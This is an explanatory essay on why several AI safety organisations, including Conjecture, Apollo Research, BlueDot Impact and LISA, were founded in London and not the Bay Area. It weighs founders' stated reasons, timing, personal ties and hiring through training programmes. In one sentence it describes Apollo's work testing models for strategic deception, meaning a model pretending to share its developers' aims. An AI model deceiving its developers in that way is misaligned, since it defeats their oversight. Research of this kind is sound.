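# Why AI safety founders chose London instead of the San Francisco Bay Area

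## London's AI safety organisations and how a choice of city can be explained

AI safety is the work of reducing serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as misuse, accidents and systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A smaller part happens in AI safety organisations, which are companies and nonprofits that exist mainly to reduce these risks and are not part of a large developer or a government. Some study how models work or test them for dangerous behaviour. Others train new researchers, run shared offices or campaign for laws. Between 2022 and 2024, several of these organisations started in London or moved there.

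The San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley and Silicon Valley, was the obvious place for AI safety founders to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs in Silicon Valley. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is also based in San Francisco. Berkeley has the older research groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California. A founder in the Bay Area could hope to be within an hour's travel of funders, first recruits and the companies developing AI models.

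London had major AI labs too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, called London the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major labs had offices. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to expand there and were taking record amounts of office space, but that expansion came too late to draw anyone to London in 2022 or 2023.

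### The organisations

Conjecture came first. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it in April 2022 as a startup for alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, an online collective that built open-source language models.

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, became an organisation in 2022 and moved to London in 2023, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

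Apollo Research followed in May 2023 with a starting team of eight. It set out to test AI models for strategic deception, which it described as a model pretending to share its developers' aims.

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office and research centre, opened in September 2023. Apollo, BlueDot and a smaller organisation, Leap Labs, all took desks there. So did several training programmes: LASR Labs, ARENA and an extension of the mentoring programme MATS. Fox describes ARENA as a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp focused on AI safety. Much of the London group therefore worked at one address, and its members probably did not choose the city independently of one another.

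ControlAI, founded in 2023, does political work. It reports that it has written draft bills for Britain and the United States. The nonprofit directory Idealist gives its location as London in the entry *ControlAI*.

| Organisation | Start in London | Main activity | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 2022 | Alignment research | Private limited company with venture capital |
| BlueDot Impact | 2023 (founded 2022) | Courses, later also grants | Company limited by guarantee |
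| Apollo Research | 2023 | Tests of AI models for deception | Project of an existing nonprofit; public benefit corporation from 2026 |
| LISA | 2023 | Shared office and research centre | Company, and since 2025 a registered charity |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Campaigns and draft legislation | Company limited by guarantee, with an American nonprofit arm |

A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, and many British nonprofits use this form. A public benefit corporation is an American for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. Apollo began without its own legal entity. The nonprofit Rethink Priorities acted as its fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that receives and administers a new project's money. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation,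 because it expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could easily meet.

### How large the field is

No published count for 2025 or 2026 appears to divide the field between London and the Bay Area. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most useful worldwide figure, about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had put the total at 400 in 2022.

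The author listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, then estimated each one's headcount by intuition after looking at its team page, LinkedIn presence and publications. Readers soon pointed out that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team, listed at 30, had passed 40. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years had always gone up on revision, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The count includes the labs' own safety teams as well as independent organisations.

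MATS paid for a fuller census in the spring of 2026. The contractor who gathered the data, almost entirely from public information, described some of the difficulties in *AI safety ecosystem research notes*. One funder was listed in senior positions at four organisations, so adding up team pages would count him four times. Contractors can be missed entirely. Other groups spend only part of their effort on AI, which the contractor estimated at 10 to 25 per cent for one fellowship. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in 2026. Dividing the count by city would add another problem, because some organisations now have staff on both sides of the Atlantic. BlueDot Impact, for example, has 20 staff, most of them in San Francisco or London.

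To give a sense of scale, Conjecture had 21 employees in 2024, four fewer than the year before, according to Endole's company-data page *Conjecture Ltd*. The London group had only a handful of founders, which limits any explanation of their choice, because where one or two of them already lived could outweigh all the city's advantages. Without a count of new organisations by city, nobody can say whether London attracted more than its share, but one can still ask why these particular founders settled there.

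### Stated reasons, structural reasons and observed behaviour

Three kinds of evidence can help explain why founders chose a city. A stated reason is one that a founder or organisation gave in public. A structural reason is a feature of a city or country that made it a better or worse place to found an organisation, whether or not any founder mentioned it. Observed behaviour covers when the founders started, whom they hired and where they later opened offices.

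Founders' stated reasons are the most direct evidence of why they chose London, but few have given any. In its announcement, Conjecture argued at some length for being a for-profit company and for keeping its research private by default, but about the city it wrote only, "We are located in London." Apollo Research was just as brief. Fox and colleagues published a list of reasons, but in a post inviting people to apply for desks and support the centre, which gave them cause to present London favourably. Their list includes the first AI safety summit and the British government's AI Safety Institute, which both date from November 2023, two months after LISA opened. The government had announced the summit that June, so LISA's founders may have counted on it, but they could hardly have chosen London for an institute that did not yet exist. The list is therefore good evidence of what they valued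 about London when they wrote it, but weaker evidence of why they had chosen it.

The facts behind structural reasons, such as visa rules, rents and salaries, are usually easy to check. It is harder to show that founders came to London because of them. For example, Conjecture and LISA both raised money for work in London, even though the concentration of large funders and venture capitalists in the Bay Area seems a strong reason to found there. Conjecture named Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, all well-known Silicon Valley investors, among its backers. LISA later raised philanthropic money, and Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025. The funders' location may still have mattered, for instance by making introductions harder to get.

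People's actions are harder to embellish than their written accounts, but they can have more than one cause. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight of MATS reported that a researcher from the programme had accepted a role at one of LISA's member organisations. This does not prove that founders came to London for its researchers. The employer and recruit were both already using the LISA office, so the hire could just as well be a result of the location as a reason for choosing it. Later moves are similarly hard to interpret. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, but by then it was a larger organisation in a much larger industry, so the move does not necessarily mean that London was the wrong choice in 2023.

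### The timing test

A cause must exist, or at least be expected, before the decision it explains, so the timing test compares the dates of the two.

The British government's AI safety taskforce, for example, could have influenced some founders' choice of London but not others'. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates the taskforce to 24 April 2023. It later became the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Conjecture's founders had registered their company on 9 March 2022, more than thirteen months before the taskforce began, according to Endole, so neither the taskforce nor the institute drew them to London. LISA's founders could have had the taskforce in mind, since the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* dates the centre's company to 19 June 2023, eight weeks after the taskforce. Apollo announced itself in May 2023,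 within weeks of the taskforce's creation, but it already had eight people and some starting money, and its founders had very likely chosen a city before the end of April.

The Apollo case shows a limit of the test. The public record gives the date of an announcement or a registration, but the decision came earlier, by an unknown interval. Registration can also lag well behind an organisation's founding. BlueDot counts 2022 as its founding year, while Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)* gives an incorporation date of 27 June 2023. The test can therefore rule out a cause that arrived after the organisation was already operating, but when the cause came first, it can show only that the explanation is possible.

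### The comparison test

Many of the usual reasons for choosing London don't favour it over the Bay Area, so they can't explain why founders chose London instead. For example, the big labs have offices in London, which sets it apart from most cities, but the Bay Area has more of them.

An explanation for choosing London also has to distinguish it from the rest of Europe. A researcher from Germany who does not want to leave family behind, or cannot get an American visa, has a good reason to stay out of California, but that reason applies equally well to Berlin, Zurich or Paris. Two readers' comments under the Conjecture announcement illustrate the difference. One reader was glad to see a new alignment lab "in Europe", and might have been just as glad to see it in Paris. The other asked about remote work on behalf of people outside San Francisco and London, as if those were the two places where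 such jobs already existed. To this second reader, London already stood out from other European cities in April 2022, before there was any taskforce or shared office.

Two reasons can together explain a choice of city that neither explains alone. For example, a visa problem may rule out the Bay Area for a founder, and the labs' offices may then make London a better choice than Zurich. This kind of explanation needs evidence for both steps, and it is easy to prove one and assume the other.

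When Apollo Research started in London, its nearest counterpart was ARC Evals, a Berkeley group that has since become the independent evaluator METR. Both tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo called the two approaches complementary, with its own being narrower and deeper. The two teams did similar work but settled in different cities in about the same period, so the work itself did not determine the location. An explanation based only on what evaluators need, such as access to labs or governments, has to account for both choices.

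Some founders may not have compared London with the Bay Area. BlueDot moved to London from Cambridge, about an hour away by train. It was a small team that grew out of Cambridge reading groups, and its realistic alternative in 2023 may have been to stay in Cambridge.

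## What founders have said, and where they already lived

### Reasons in the public record

LISA's announcement has the fullest public list of reasons for doing AI safety work in London. Fox and colleagues gave five:

- All the major labs had offices in the city.
- Many researchers and software engineers in London wanted to work on AI safety but would not or could not move to the Bay Area, because of visas, partners, family or culture.
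- The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit, set up a safety institute and made immigration easier for researchers. Officials and researchers were also within 30 minutes of one another.
- Transport links made London a good short-term base for visitors from the United States, the rest of Europe and other parts of Britain.
- Training programmes such as MATS, ARENA and LASR Labs brought regular groups of new researchers and mentors to the city.

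Most of the reasons on this list involve immigration. Fox and colleagues said visas were one of the things that kept researchers out of California, and they listed easier immigration as one of the government's contributions. They also thought the training programmes came to London in particular because British immigration rules were easier than American ones. The list doesn't include salaries, rent, investors or time zones. It also leaves out any disadvantages, as one would expect in a post meant to attract members and supporters.

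Most of these points explain why a researcher would stay in London or why a shared office would do well there, not why a founder would move there from another country. Still, some founders helped write the list. Leaders of LISA's member organisations, including Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, sat on its advisory board, and everyone on the board helped write the announcement. It is probably the closest Hobbhahn has come to a public explanation since he started Apollo, but because eleven people wrote it, we can't tell which reasons mattered to each of them.

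Conjecture's founders said a little more about London in an online Q&A in April 2022 than in their announcement. When a reader asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, the Berkeley group, they wrote mainly about research, then added that Conjecture was a for-profit company and was in London: "Not everyone lives out in the Bay", which is more a joke than a reason. They also said that they strongly encouraged staff to work together in one city, but that some could not move to London at all. Choosing London made some hires harder, as choosing San Francisco would have.

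Connor Leahy, Conjecture's first chief executive, gave two reasons for choosing London in an interview that July. Conjecture could recruit people in Europe who could not come to the United States. Leahy also thought that Redwood and Anthropic were pursuing rather similar research, and he wanted Conjecture to be a separate bet, with different ideas, people and location. If the Berkeley groups were all making the same mistake, a group elsewhere might avoid it.

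Both arguments favour leaving the Bay Area, but neither favours London in particular. A company in Paris or Berlin would also have been a separate bet, and it could have recruited many of the same people. In one respect recruiting would have been easier there, because Britain had ended free movement for European Union citizens at the start of 2021, so a French or German engineer generally needed a visa to work in London but not in Berlin. Leahy was also speaking several months after the company had started, and he said in the same interview that it lacked the money to hire everyone it wanted. Describing London's untapped recruits would have helped him with funders, whether or not they were the original reason for choosing the city. But his account agrees with that of Demis Hassabis, who said he built DeepMind in London mainly because he knew the talent was there, according to Fortune (2026).

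According to Leahy, Nat Friedman, who was then running the software company GitHub, wrote to EleutherAI in the autumn of 2021 to offer help. Both men were in Germany, and they met for coffee. Friedman asked whether Leahy had ever thought of starting a company and invited him to the Bay Area to talk. Leahy went, and used the trip to approach other investors and philanthropic funders. He had won over at least one Bay Area investor before Conjecture existed, so a lack of contacts there can't explain why he founded the company somewhere else. His investors don't seem to have insisted that it be based in California either.

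Conjecture's staff also kept going back to the Bay Area, so they knew what they were missing by being in London. In 2022 they spent a month there meeting researchers and raising money, and on one day about eleven of them were working from a shared office.

### Hobbhahn's comparison of cities in 2022

Hobbhahn does not appear to have published his reasons for putting Apollo in London, but he had written about where effective altruists should build their next hubs. He and several co-authors published a long post on the question in March 2022, fourteen months before Apollo's launch, when he was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of the people and much of the money in AI safety came from it. Many of its members were living temporarily in the Bahamas at the time. Hobbhahn and his co-authors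 took this as a sign that people would move for a good enough reason, though they didn't think the Bahamas were a good place to stay.

They proposed nine criteria for a hub and sorted them roughly by importance, while inviting readers to reorder them.

| Criterion, in the authors' order | What they had in mind |
|---|---|
| Local culture and social environment | Like-minded people, and outsiders working on similar problems, such as AI researchers in the Bay Area |
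| Quality of life | Cost of living, walkability, health care, child care, housing and crime |
| Economic regulation | How easily one can set up unusual kinds of company, hire foreigners and take foreign investment |
| Governance institutions | Nearness to governments and international bodies with real influence |
| Research environment | Universities, companies, grants and collaborators |
| Immigration and visas | How quickly someone from abroad can arrive and start a job |
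| Time zone | Overlap with the Bay Area and London, the two largest existing hubs |
| Language | Whether English is enough for daily life and for dealing with officials |
| War between great powers | The risk that the city becomes a target |

They then went through about twenty places, starting with the most obvious, the Bay Area and then London. The Bay Area offered a great environment for startups, many nearby AI labs, pleasant weather and a large international pool of talent. Its drawbacks were a very high cost of living, cities that are hard to walk around and, potentially, the expense of raising children. London had a great economic and cultural environment, a large effective altruism scene and the main offices of several relevant organisations, including DeepMind and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Its drawbacks were the high cost of living and the possible effects of Brexit.

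Someone who had read only this post would have expected Hobbhahn to found an AI safety organisation in London or the Bay Area, and would probably have guessed the Bay Area. The post used AI research in the Bay Area as its example under the most important criterion, and listed nearness to many labs as an advantage of the Bay Area alone. Both places were expensive and English-speaking, and the post used both as reference points for time zones.

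The post contains some support for London. It leaves out most American cities because of a strong dislike of their design, with exceptions only where important companies or public bodies make up for it, clearly including the Bay Area. It also ranks governance above the research environment, on the grounds that good research depends mostly on having the right people in one place. That could be an argument for a capital city, but the post doesn't make it for London. It praises Washington, Berlin and Brussels for access to politics, while its entry on London doesn't mention the British government.

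Their view of visas is surprising given LISA's list. Hobbhahn and his co-authors thought that skilled workers could probably move between rich Western countries fairly easily, and worried more about people from poorer ones. A German with a doctorate in machine learning would be in the first group. Hobbhahn may have changed his mind when he looked into American visas for himself or for Apollo's first employees, but in March 2022 he did not treat them as a reason to avoid the United States.

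The post is better evidence of why Hobbhahn left Tübingen. He and one co-author disclosed that they lived there and wrote that, for alignment research, it might just be a worse version of Zurich. Hobbhahn added that the local research was far from AI safety and that he was frustrated with how narrow-minded parts of the faculty were about alignment. Years later, in Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he nonetheless called the town by far the best place in Germany, and arguably in Europe, to learn about AI.

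Choosing an office for a research group of eight is also different from choosing a hub for a whole movement, because the office has to suit the group's first few members rather than people with all kinds of jobs. If most of those members already had a reason to be in London, the post would be a poor guide to Apollo's choice.

### Founding where one already lives

A much simpler explanation than labs, ministers or visas is that people start organisations where they or their friends already live. Members of the rationalist community, a group interested in reasoning and AI risk that had gathered around Berkeley, used to joke about this. *The rationalist community's location problem*, written during the pandemic, listed the places that people kept proposing as a better home than Berkeley, including New York, London, Prague, a castle and, finally, "Wherever the speaker is from".

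The same discussion shows how strongly existing ties keep people where they live. Contributors complained about Berkeley's rents, fires and crime, and remote work had made leaving easier than ever, but hundreds of people had jobs, houses, schools and friends there. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that the institute was very seriously considering a move, most likely to Canada, and that moving is much harder for people who live near many friends and colleagues. The institute is still in Berkeley. If such ties kept organisations in Berkeley even though many of their members disliked it, similar ties could have kept British founders in Britain.

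*Home Sweet Home* (2012), Michael Dahl and Olav Sorenson's study of comprehensive data on Danish startups, found the same tendency among entrepreneurs in general. Entrepreneurs tended, even more than employees, to settle in regions where they had deep roots. If founders stay at home mainly to be near family and friends, they may be giving up a better location, and their companies should do worse. If they stay because they know local employees, customers and lenders, their companies should do better. In the Danish data, companies survived longer and made higher annual profits in regions where their founders had lived longer. The advantage was about as large as that of having worked in the same industry before.

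So staying near home can be a sound business decision as well as a sentimental one. But the Danish result needs some care when applied to AI safety. A bakery or a building firm depends on local customers, while an AI safety organisation in 2022 depended on a few hundred specialists scattered over several countries, many of whom knew one another from online forums and short programmes. Its founder's useful connections may therefore be far from home. Moving between Danish regions also requires no visa or new language, so the study offers little evidence about people who crossed a border to found a company.

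BlueDot Impact fits the simple explanation that founders stayed near where they already lived. It moved only the short distance from Cambridge to London. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, comes from Wales, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan*. This is enough to explain why the organisation stayed in Britain, without assuming that London had advantages over San Francisco.

### Conjecture's three founders

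Conjecture is a harder case, because at least one of its founders, and probably two, came from abroad. Leahy is German-American. According to *Transcript of Currents 038*, from The Jim Rutt Show, his day job in 2021 was at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. He was still in Germany when he met Friedman that autumn. If he holds American citizenship, visa rules would not have stopped him from moving to California, and would have affected Conjecture only through his co-founders and the people he hoped to hire.

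Gabriel Alfour had founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy, according to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*. He met Leahy through EleutherAI, which Sid Black, the third founder, had also helped start. MATS's biography *Sid Black* covers his research and his later job at the British government's AI Safety Institute, but not where he lived before Conjecture. If Black was already in London, the company had a personal reason to go there, and the simple explanation would be somewhat more plausible.

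Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, described a group of seven "from across the globe" who met in a tiny coworking space in central London, which suggests that they were newcomers. Such a team has no common home, so most members would have to move wherever the company went, and a preference for home could not settle the choice. They needed a place that all or most of them could reach, where they could work in English and hire others like themselves. London is an obvious candidate. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, and none of the three founders has put it that way in writing.

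Whether London was the founders' home or their meeting place also affects what we can infer about their motives. A founder who stayed where they already lived may never have considered San Francisco. Leahy, however, had flown there to raise money and then moved to a third country. People who make such a move have usually compared some options, even if they never write the comparison down.

### Apollo and its ties to Conjecture

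Hobbhahn also moved to Britain. He grew up in Nuremberg and came to work on AI safety, according to an autumn 2023 profile in Prospect, whose journalist met him at Apollo's shared office in Whitechapel. His CV lists a part-time fellowship at the research group Epoch from June 2022 to April 2023, then Apollo from May. He was still writing his thesis for Tübingen at the time. He seems to have had no earlier job that brought him to London.

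He had, however, spent time in Berkeley. That winter he was one of 58 participants in a round of the MATS training programme, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. The round consisted of six weeks online, then two months in Berkeley. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Hobbhahn later said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the programme had let many of them get to know each other and each other's work without committing to anything.

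Apollo started in London even though some of the relationships behind it formed in Berkeley, a short distance from Redwood and ARC Evals. But the people Hobbhahn met in Berkeley did not necessarily live there. MATS brings in participants from many countries for a few weeks, and most of them have to go somewhere else when it ends. Where Apollo's first members could work together afterwards therefore matters more than where they met.

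Lee Sharkey, who founded Apollo with Hobbhahn, had a clear connection to London because he had been a researcher at Conjecture, a company based there. He worked there before Apollo launched, so this connection could have influenced the choice of city, unlike the AI Safety Institute, which was created later. It's also a more ordinary reason than those on LISA's list. When two or three people start something together and one of them already has colleagues in a city, the others may join him there.

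ControlAI has an even closer connection to Conjecture. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked at Conjecture, Alfour became an adviser to ControlAI, and Leahy now directs ControlAI's work in the United States. Conjecture was also the fiscal sponsor of the London activities of MATS and ARENA, two of the programmes that later took desks at LISA. In April 2022 Leahy said he hoped Conjecture's office would become a European hub for AI safety. The office did not quite become one, since LISA took over that role, but much of the London group has some link to Conjecture.

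This makes it harder to treat the London organisations as independent choices of the city. If Conjecture had opened in Paris, Sharkey and Miotti might well have been there a year later, and at least two other organisations might have started there. Much of the answer therefore depends on one decision by three people in late 2021 or early 2022. BlueDot would still have been in Britain and DeepMind in London, so the city would probably have had some AI safety organisations anyway, though perhaps noticeably fewer.

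The idea that founders went where their friends were can explain almost any outcome, because people in a small international field have acquaintances in Berkeley, Oxford, London and Berlin. If Apollo had opened in Berkeley, one could have pointed to Hobbhahn's two months there and his mentor at Anthropic. The argument is convincing only where a founder had a specific tie to one city, such as a colleague or a job, before choosing. Sharkey had such a tie through his job at Conjecture, but nothing as specific is on record for Leahy or Alfour.

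### Europeans who founded in the Bay Area

Some Europeans instead started AI safety organisations in California after studying or working there. Adam Gleave, who is British and studied at Cambridge, went to the University of California, Berkeley, for his doctorate. In 2022 he co-founded FAR AI, a research nonprofit, in Berkeley. Beth Barnes, who is also British, worked at OpenAI in San Francisco before she started ARC Evals in Berkeley.

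Neither of them appears to have said publicly why they chose the city, and there may have been little to explain, since both had been in the Bay Area for some time and founded their organisations among people they already worked with. They came from Britain but did not return to London to do so. In staying close to where they already were, they are more like BlueDot's founders than like Leahy or Hobbhahn.

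Gleave and Barnes are a small and favourable sample, because both had already found a way to live in the United States, through a university and an employer. Europeans who wanted to do the same but failed to get a visa would not be among the founders of Bay Area organisations, and some of them may have founded organisations in London instead. The comparison therefore supports the idea that founders start organisations where they last studied or worked, but it cannot show that Europeans were free to choose California.

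Hobbhahn spent a winter in Berkeley and met future colleagues there, but his place on a training programme was temporary and he had an unfinished thesis in Germany, which helps to explain why he left. Gleave, by contrast, had a university place in the Bay Area, and Barnes had a job there.

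## Hiring researchers trained in London

Leahy hoped to hire people in Europe who could not come to the United States. This is part of a broader argument for London, which has many capable machine-learning researchers. Some of them want to work on AI safety, and many of those will not move to California, so a small organisation in London can hire people it could not hire in San Francisco or Berkeley.

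London undisputedly has capable researchers, but nobody seems to have counted how many of them want to do safety work, or how many of those would turn down a job in California. The argument also leaves out local competition, since a researcher who insists on staying in London is easy to hire only if no larger employer there wants them too.

### DeepMind's early advantage

DeepMind is the usual precedent. Demis Hassabis co-founded it in London in 2010 and kept it there after Google bought it in 2014. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main reason was the talent, which American companies were overlooking. He expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for "about four or five years". He also wanted to show that Britain could build such a company, and he calls himself a bit of an underdog.

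This was a reasonable bet in 2010 because hardly anyone was hiring for that kind of work. AI had few commercial successes, and Hassabis recalls that "nothing was working". A new PhD in London who wanted to build general AI could stay in a university, take another kind of job or leave the country. A company offering full-time work on it had few rivals in Britain, and it didn't need to outbid Silicon Valley, which wasn't pursuing these researchers.

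The four or five years from 2010 ended in 2014 or 2015, about when Google bought DeepMind. DeepMind's success then changed the conditions that had helped it. According to Hassabis, American investors and large technology companies realised that advanced research could be profitable outside Silicon Valley, and many of them now have their European head offices in London. DeepMind also grew to employ thousands of researchers. Founders who arrived in 2022 therefore found far more trained people in London than Hassabis had, and far more companies trying to hire them.

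The precedent may still hold for a smaller group of researchers. By early 2022 American companies were no longer overlooking London's machine-learning researchers, but those who wanted to work full-time on safety, outside a large developer, had very few places to apply. Conjecture could hope to hire them without competition for a while. This is an inference, though it agrees with what Leahy said about recruiting.

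Hassabis gave this account in 2026, after DeepMind had succeeded in London, and people tend to remember their successful decisions as better planned than they were. He is also a Londoner, so people's tendency to found companies where they already live explains DeepMind's location about as well as London's talent does.

### Where the first staff came from

Very few of the founders and first employees of London's AI safety organisations, and possibly none, seem to be former DeepMind staff. This suggests that DeepMind did not train the people who built these organisations.

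Apollo Research named eight starting members in 2023. At least three had worked at Conjecture: Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who soon left Apollo. Hobbhahn came from Tübingen, Epoch and MATS. Jérémy Scheurer had a master's degree from ETH Zurich and had worked at the Berkeley nonprofit FAR AI on aligning language models with human preferences, according to MATS's *Jérémy Scheurer*. Mikita Balesni had held a visiting post at the University of Tartu in Estonia and done safety research at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to The Org's directory entry *Mikita Balesni*. That initiative ran MATS in its early years, so his research there was probably part of the programme. The other two were Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist, and Chris Akin, who ran operations. Neither appears to have come from DeepMind.

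Apollo's largest source of staff was another London safety organisation, and two of its eight staff had probably been through MATS. The universities on record for Hobbhahn, Scheurer and Balesni are in Germany, Switzerland, Estonia and the United States. They did not get their academic training in London, though it may have been a good place for them to meet or work.

Conjecture relied even less on researchers trained in London. Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI. It also mentioned researchers who had previously worked independently and named one, Adam Shimi, who was to manage a group of outside researchers and an incubator for new ones. It accepted posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, as job applications. People who collaborate online can live anywhere, so Conjecture mostly brought its researchers to London rather than finding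 them there.

In the same announcement, Conjecture also sought infrastructure engineers with supercomputing experience and one or two web developers. These jobs didn't require one of the few hundred specialists in AI safety. London could have helped Conjecture fill them because it is a large city with many technology companies, but San Francisco has the same advantage. The first Conjecture researchers whose backgrounds are public came by other routes.

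The smaller organisations fit this pattern. MATS calls Leap Labs one of its spin-outs. LISA's co-founders include Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who run MATS and studied physics, Kidd at the University of Queensland and Smith at Stanford. Conjecture's founders and Shimi, Apollo's eight, and Kidd and Smith make fourteen people, none of whom appears to have come from DeepMind. Conjecture grew to more than 20 employees within about a year, and some of the others may have worked at DeepMind, but former DeepMind staff were not the core of the London group.

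One possible reason is that DeepMind had its own safety team. A researcher there who became worried about advanced AI could move to it without giving up their salary, colleagues or access to large models. DeepMind may therefore have kept many of the senior people a new safety organisation would most have wanted to hire.

DeepMind provided the London organisations with teachers and advisers. Its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, lecture at ARENA and supervise projects at LASR Labs. One of them, Neel Nanda, mentored Joseph Bloom at MATS, and Bloom now leads the model transparency team at AISI. In 2024, Apollo appointed Tom McGrath, formerly of DeepMind, as one of its first official advisers. Evening talks and shared lunches are easier in the same city, though an organisation in Berkeley could have consulted these people by video.

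### MATS, ARENA and LASR Labs

Most people who now join the London organisations without previous safety work can gain safety experience through MATS, ARENA or LASR Labs. At LASR Labs, each small team writes a research paper under a supervisor.

| Programme | Place and length | Size of a recent intake | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley and London, 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months | About 120 places for about 2,200 applicants, summer 2026 | 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security |
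| ARENA | London, 5 weeks | 27 starters from 571 applicants, May 2026 | 6 of 26 finishers had a full-time safety job to go to |
| LASR Labs | London, 13 weeks | Teams of three or four | 90% of alumni work in AI safety or security |

MATS is by far the largest programme. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. MATS is now moving to three rounds a year and has added a track for people who want to found organisations. Even without such a track, around 10 per cent of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo and Leap Labs, by the winter of 2025–26, according to MATS.

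But MATS's placement figure covers Berkeley and London together, and a participant's mentor largely determines the city. About half the participants come from outside the United States. Some of those who train in Berkeley will later work in London, as Hobbhahn did, and others will do the reverse. The accuracy of the 75 per cent figure also depends on MATS's information about its former participants. According to an analysis of the programme's 2025 alumni survey, which drew 123 replies, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Such results are better treated as an upper limit on MATS's influence, as the analysis recommends.

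Six of the 26 people who finished ARENA's course in June 2026 had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had accepted or received their offers before the course began. ARENA therefore didn't find them these jobs, though it may have prepared them for the work. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA and the LISA office. Another thirteen were applying for jobs in the field or planned to. At the end of the previous course, in February 2026, ARENA counted only four of 29 participants in hiring processes, and credited one of these to the course.

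That is a small direct result for two courses, though some participants will have found jobs later. The contacts they made may matter more. Participants rated being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 for its contribution to their experience, and many said they learned most about the field over shared lunches and dinners. Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave careers talks at both courses, so he had a chance to meet 55 selected and newly trained people in Apollo's own neighbourhood.

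LASR Labs reports the highest placement rate, 90 per cent. The employers it names include AISI, Apollo, the European Union's AI Act office, OpenAI's dangerous-capabilities team and Coefficient Giving. Only some of those jobs are in London, and only some are at independent organisations. Supervisors have come from AISI, Apollo and Google DeepMind, and many alumni have continued to work with them. After thirteen weeks on a joint paper, a supervisor knows someone's work much better than after an interview.

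In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the most persuasive evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Apollo said its first team was unusually large partly because many members had already worked together. If employers hire people they have seen at work, a training programme in the same building is more useful to them than a long list of applicants abroad.

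The same interviews cast doubt on how much London's programmes relieve the worst shortage, which is of senior researchers. The organisations had plenty of promising juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they could take on very few beginners, and a five-week course can't produce a research lead. Kidd described a similar shortage in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The typical MATS participant was 27, about a fifth had no degree yet, and hiring managers with money to spend still struggled to find people who met their standard.

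In 2023, by contrast, Apollo Research said it had enough research ideas and managers to take on more people, but lacked engineers, hands-on researchers and the money to pay them. Newly trained recruits would have been more useful to it then than they are to a typical organisation now. Apollo wrote that its first hiring round that summer aimed for three to seven offers across two teams. Even a small local supply of recruits could have filled those places.

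These programmes bring people to London from elsewhere, and some stay after their training, subject to immigration rules. Participants in ARENA's latest course came from Britain, the European Union, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. LASR Labs pays for flights. The programmes could not have attracted Conjecture, which was in London before they started. Their influence on Apollo is less clear, because MATS had already helped to form its team but most of the London training was still to come. The programmes best explain LISA's choice of London, because two of its co-founders ran the largest one and could expect to send recruits through the office.

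### Competition from the labs and AISI

Frontier labs and AISI want many of the same people, and the labs can pay more. This could remove London's hiring advantage, because someone who refuses to leave the city can still take a job at DeepMind.

Apollo had this trouble. It said at its launch that it paid below competitive salaries. A year later, it wrote in *The First Year Of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) that limited funding had made it harder to hire and keep people, some of whom went into industry instead. It could not match their salary expectations, and it could not promise jobs quickly or firmly enough while it was still raising money. Even a candidate who would accept lower pay to work on safety may not wait months for an offer that depends on a grant.

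Nevertheless, Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Its evaluations team later reached eleven, including two of the eight starting members, according to Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. So a small organisation could recruit in London while paying less than the labs, at least on that scale, though Apollo's own account suggests that it sometimes didn't get its first choices. Conjecture instead advertised pay competitive with the largest American technology companies, which its venture capital made possible for a time.

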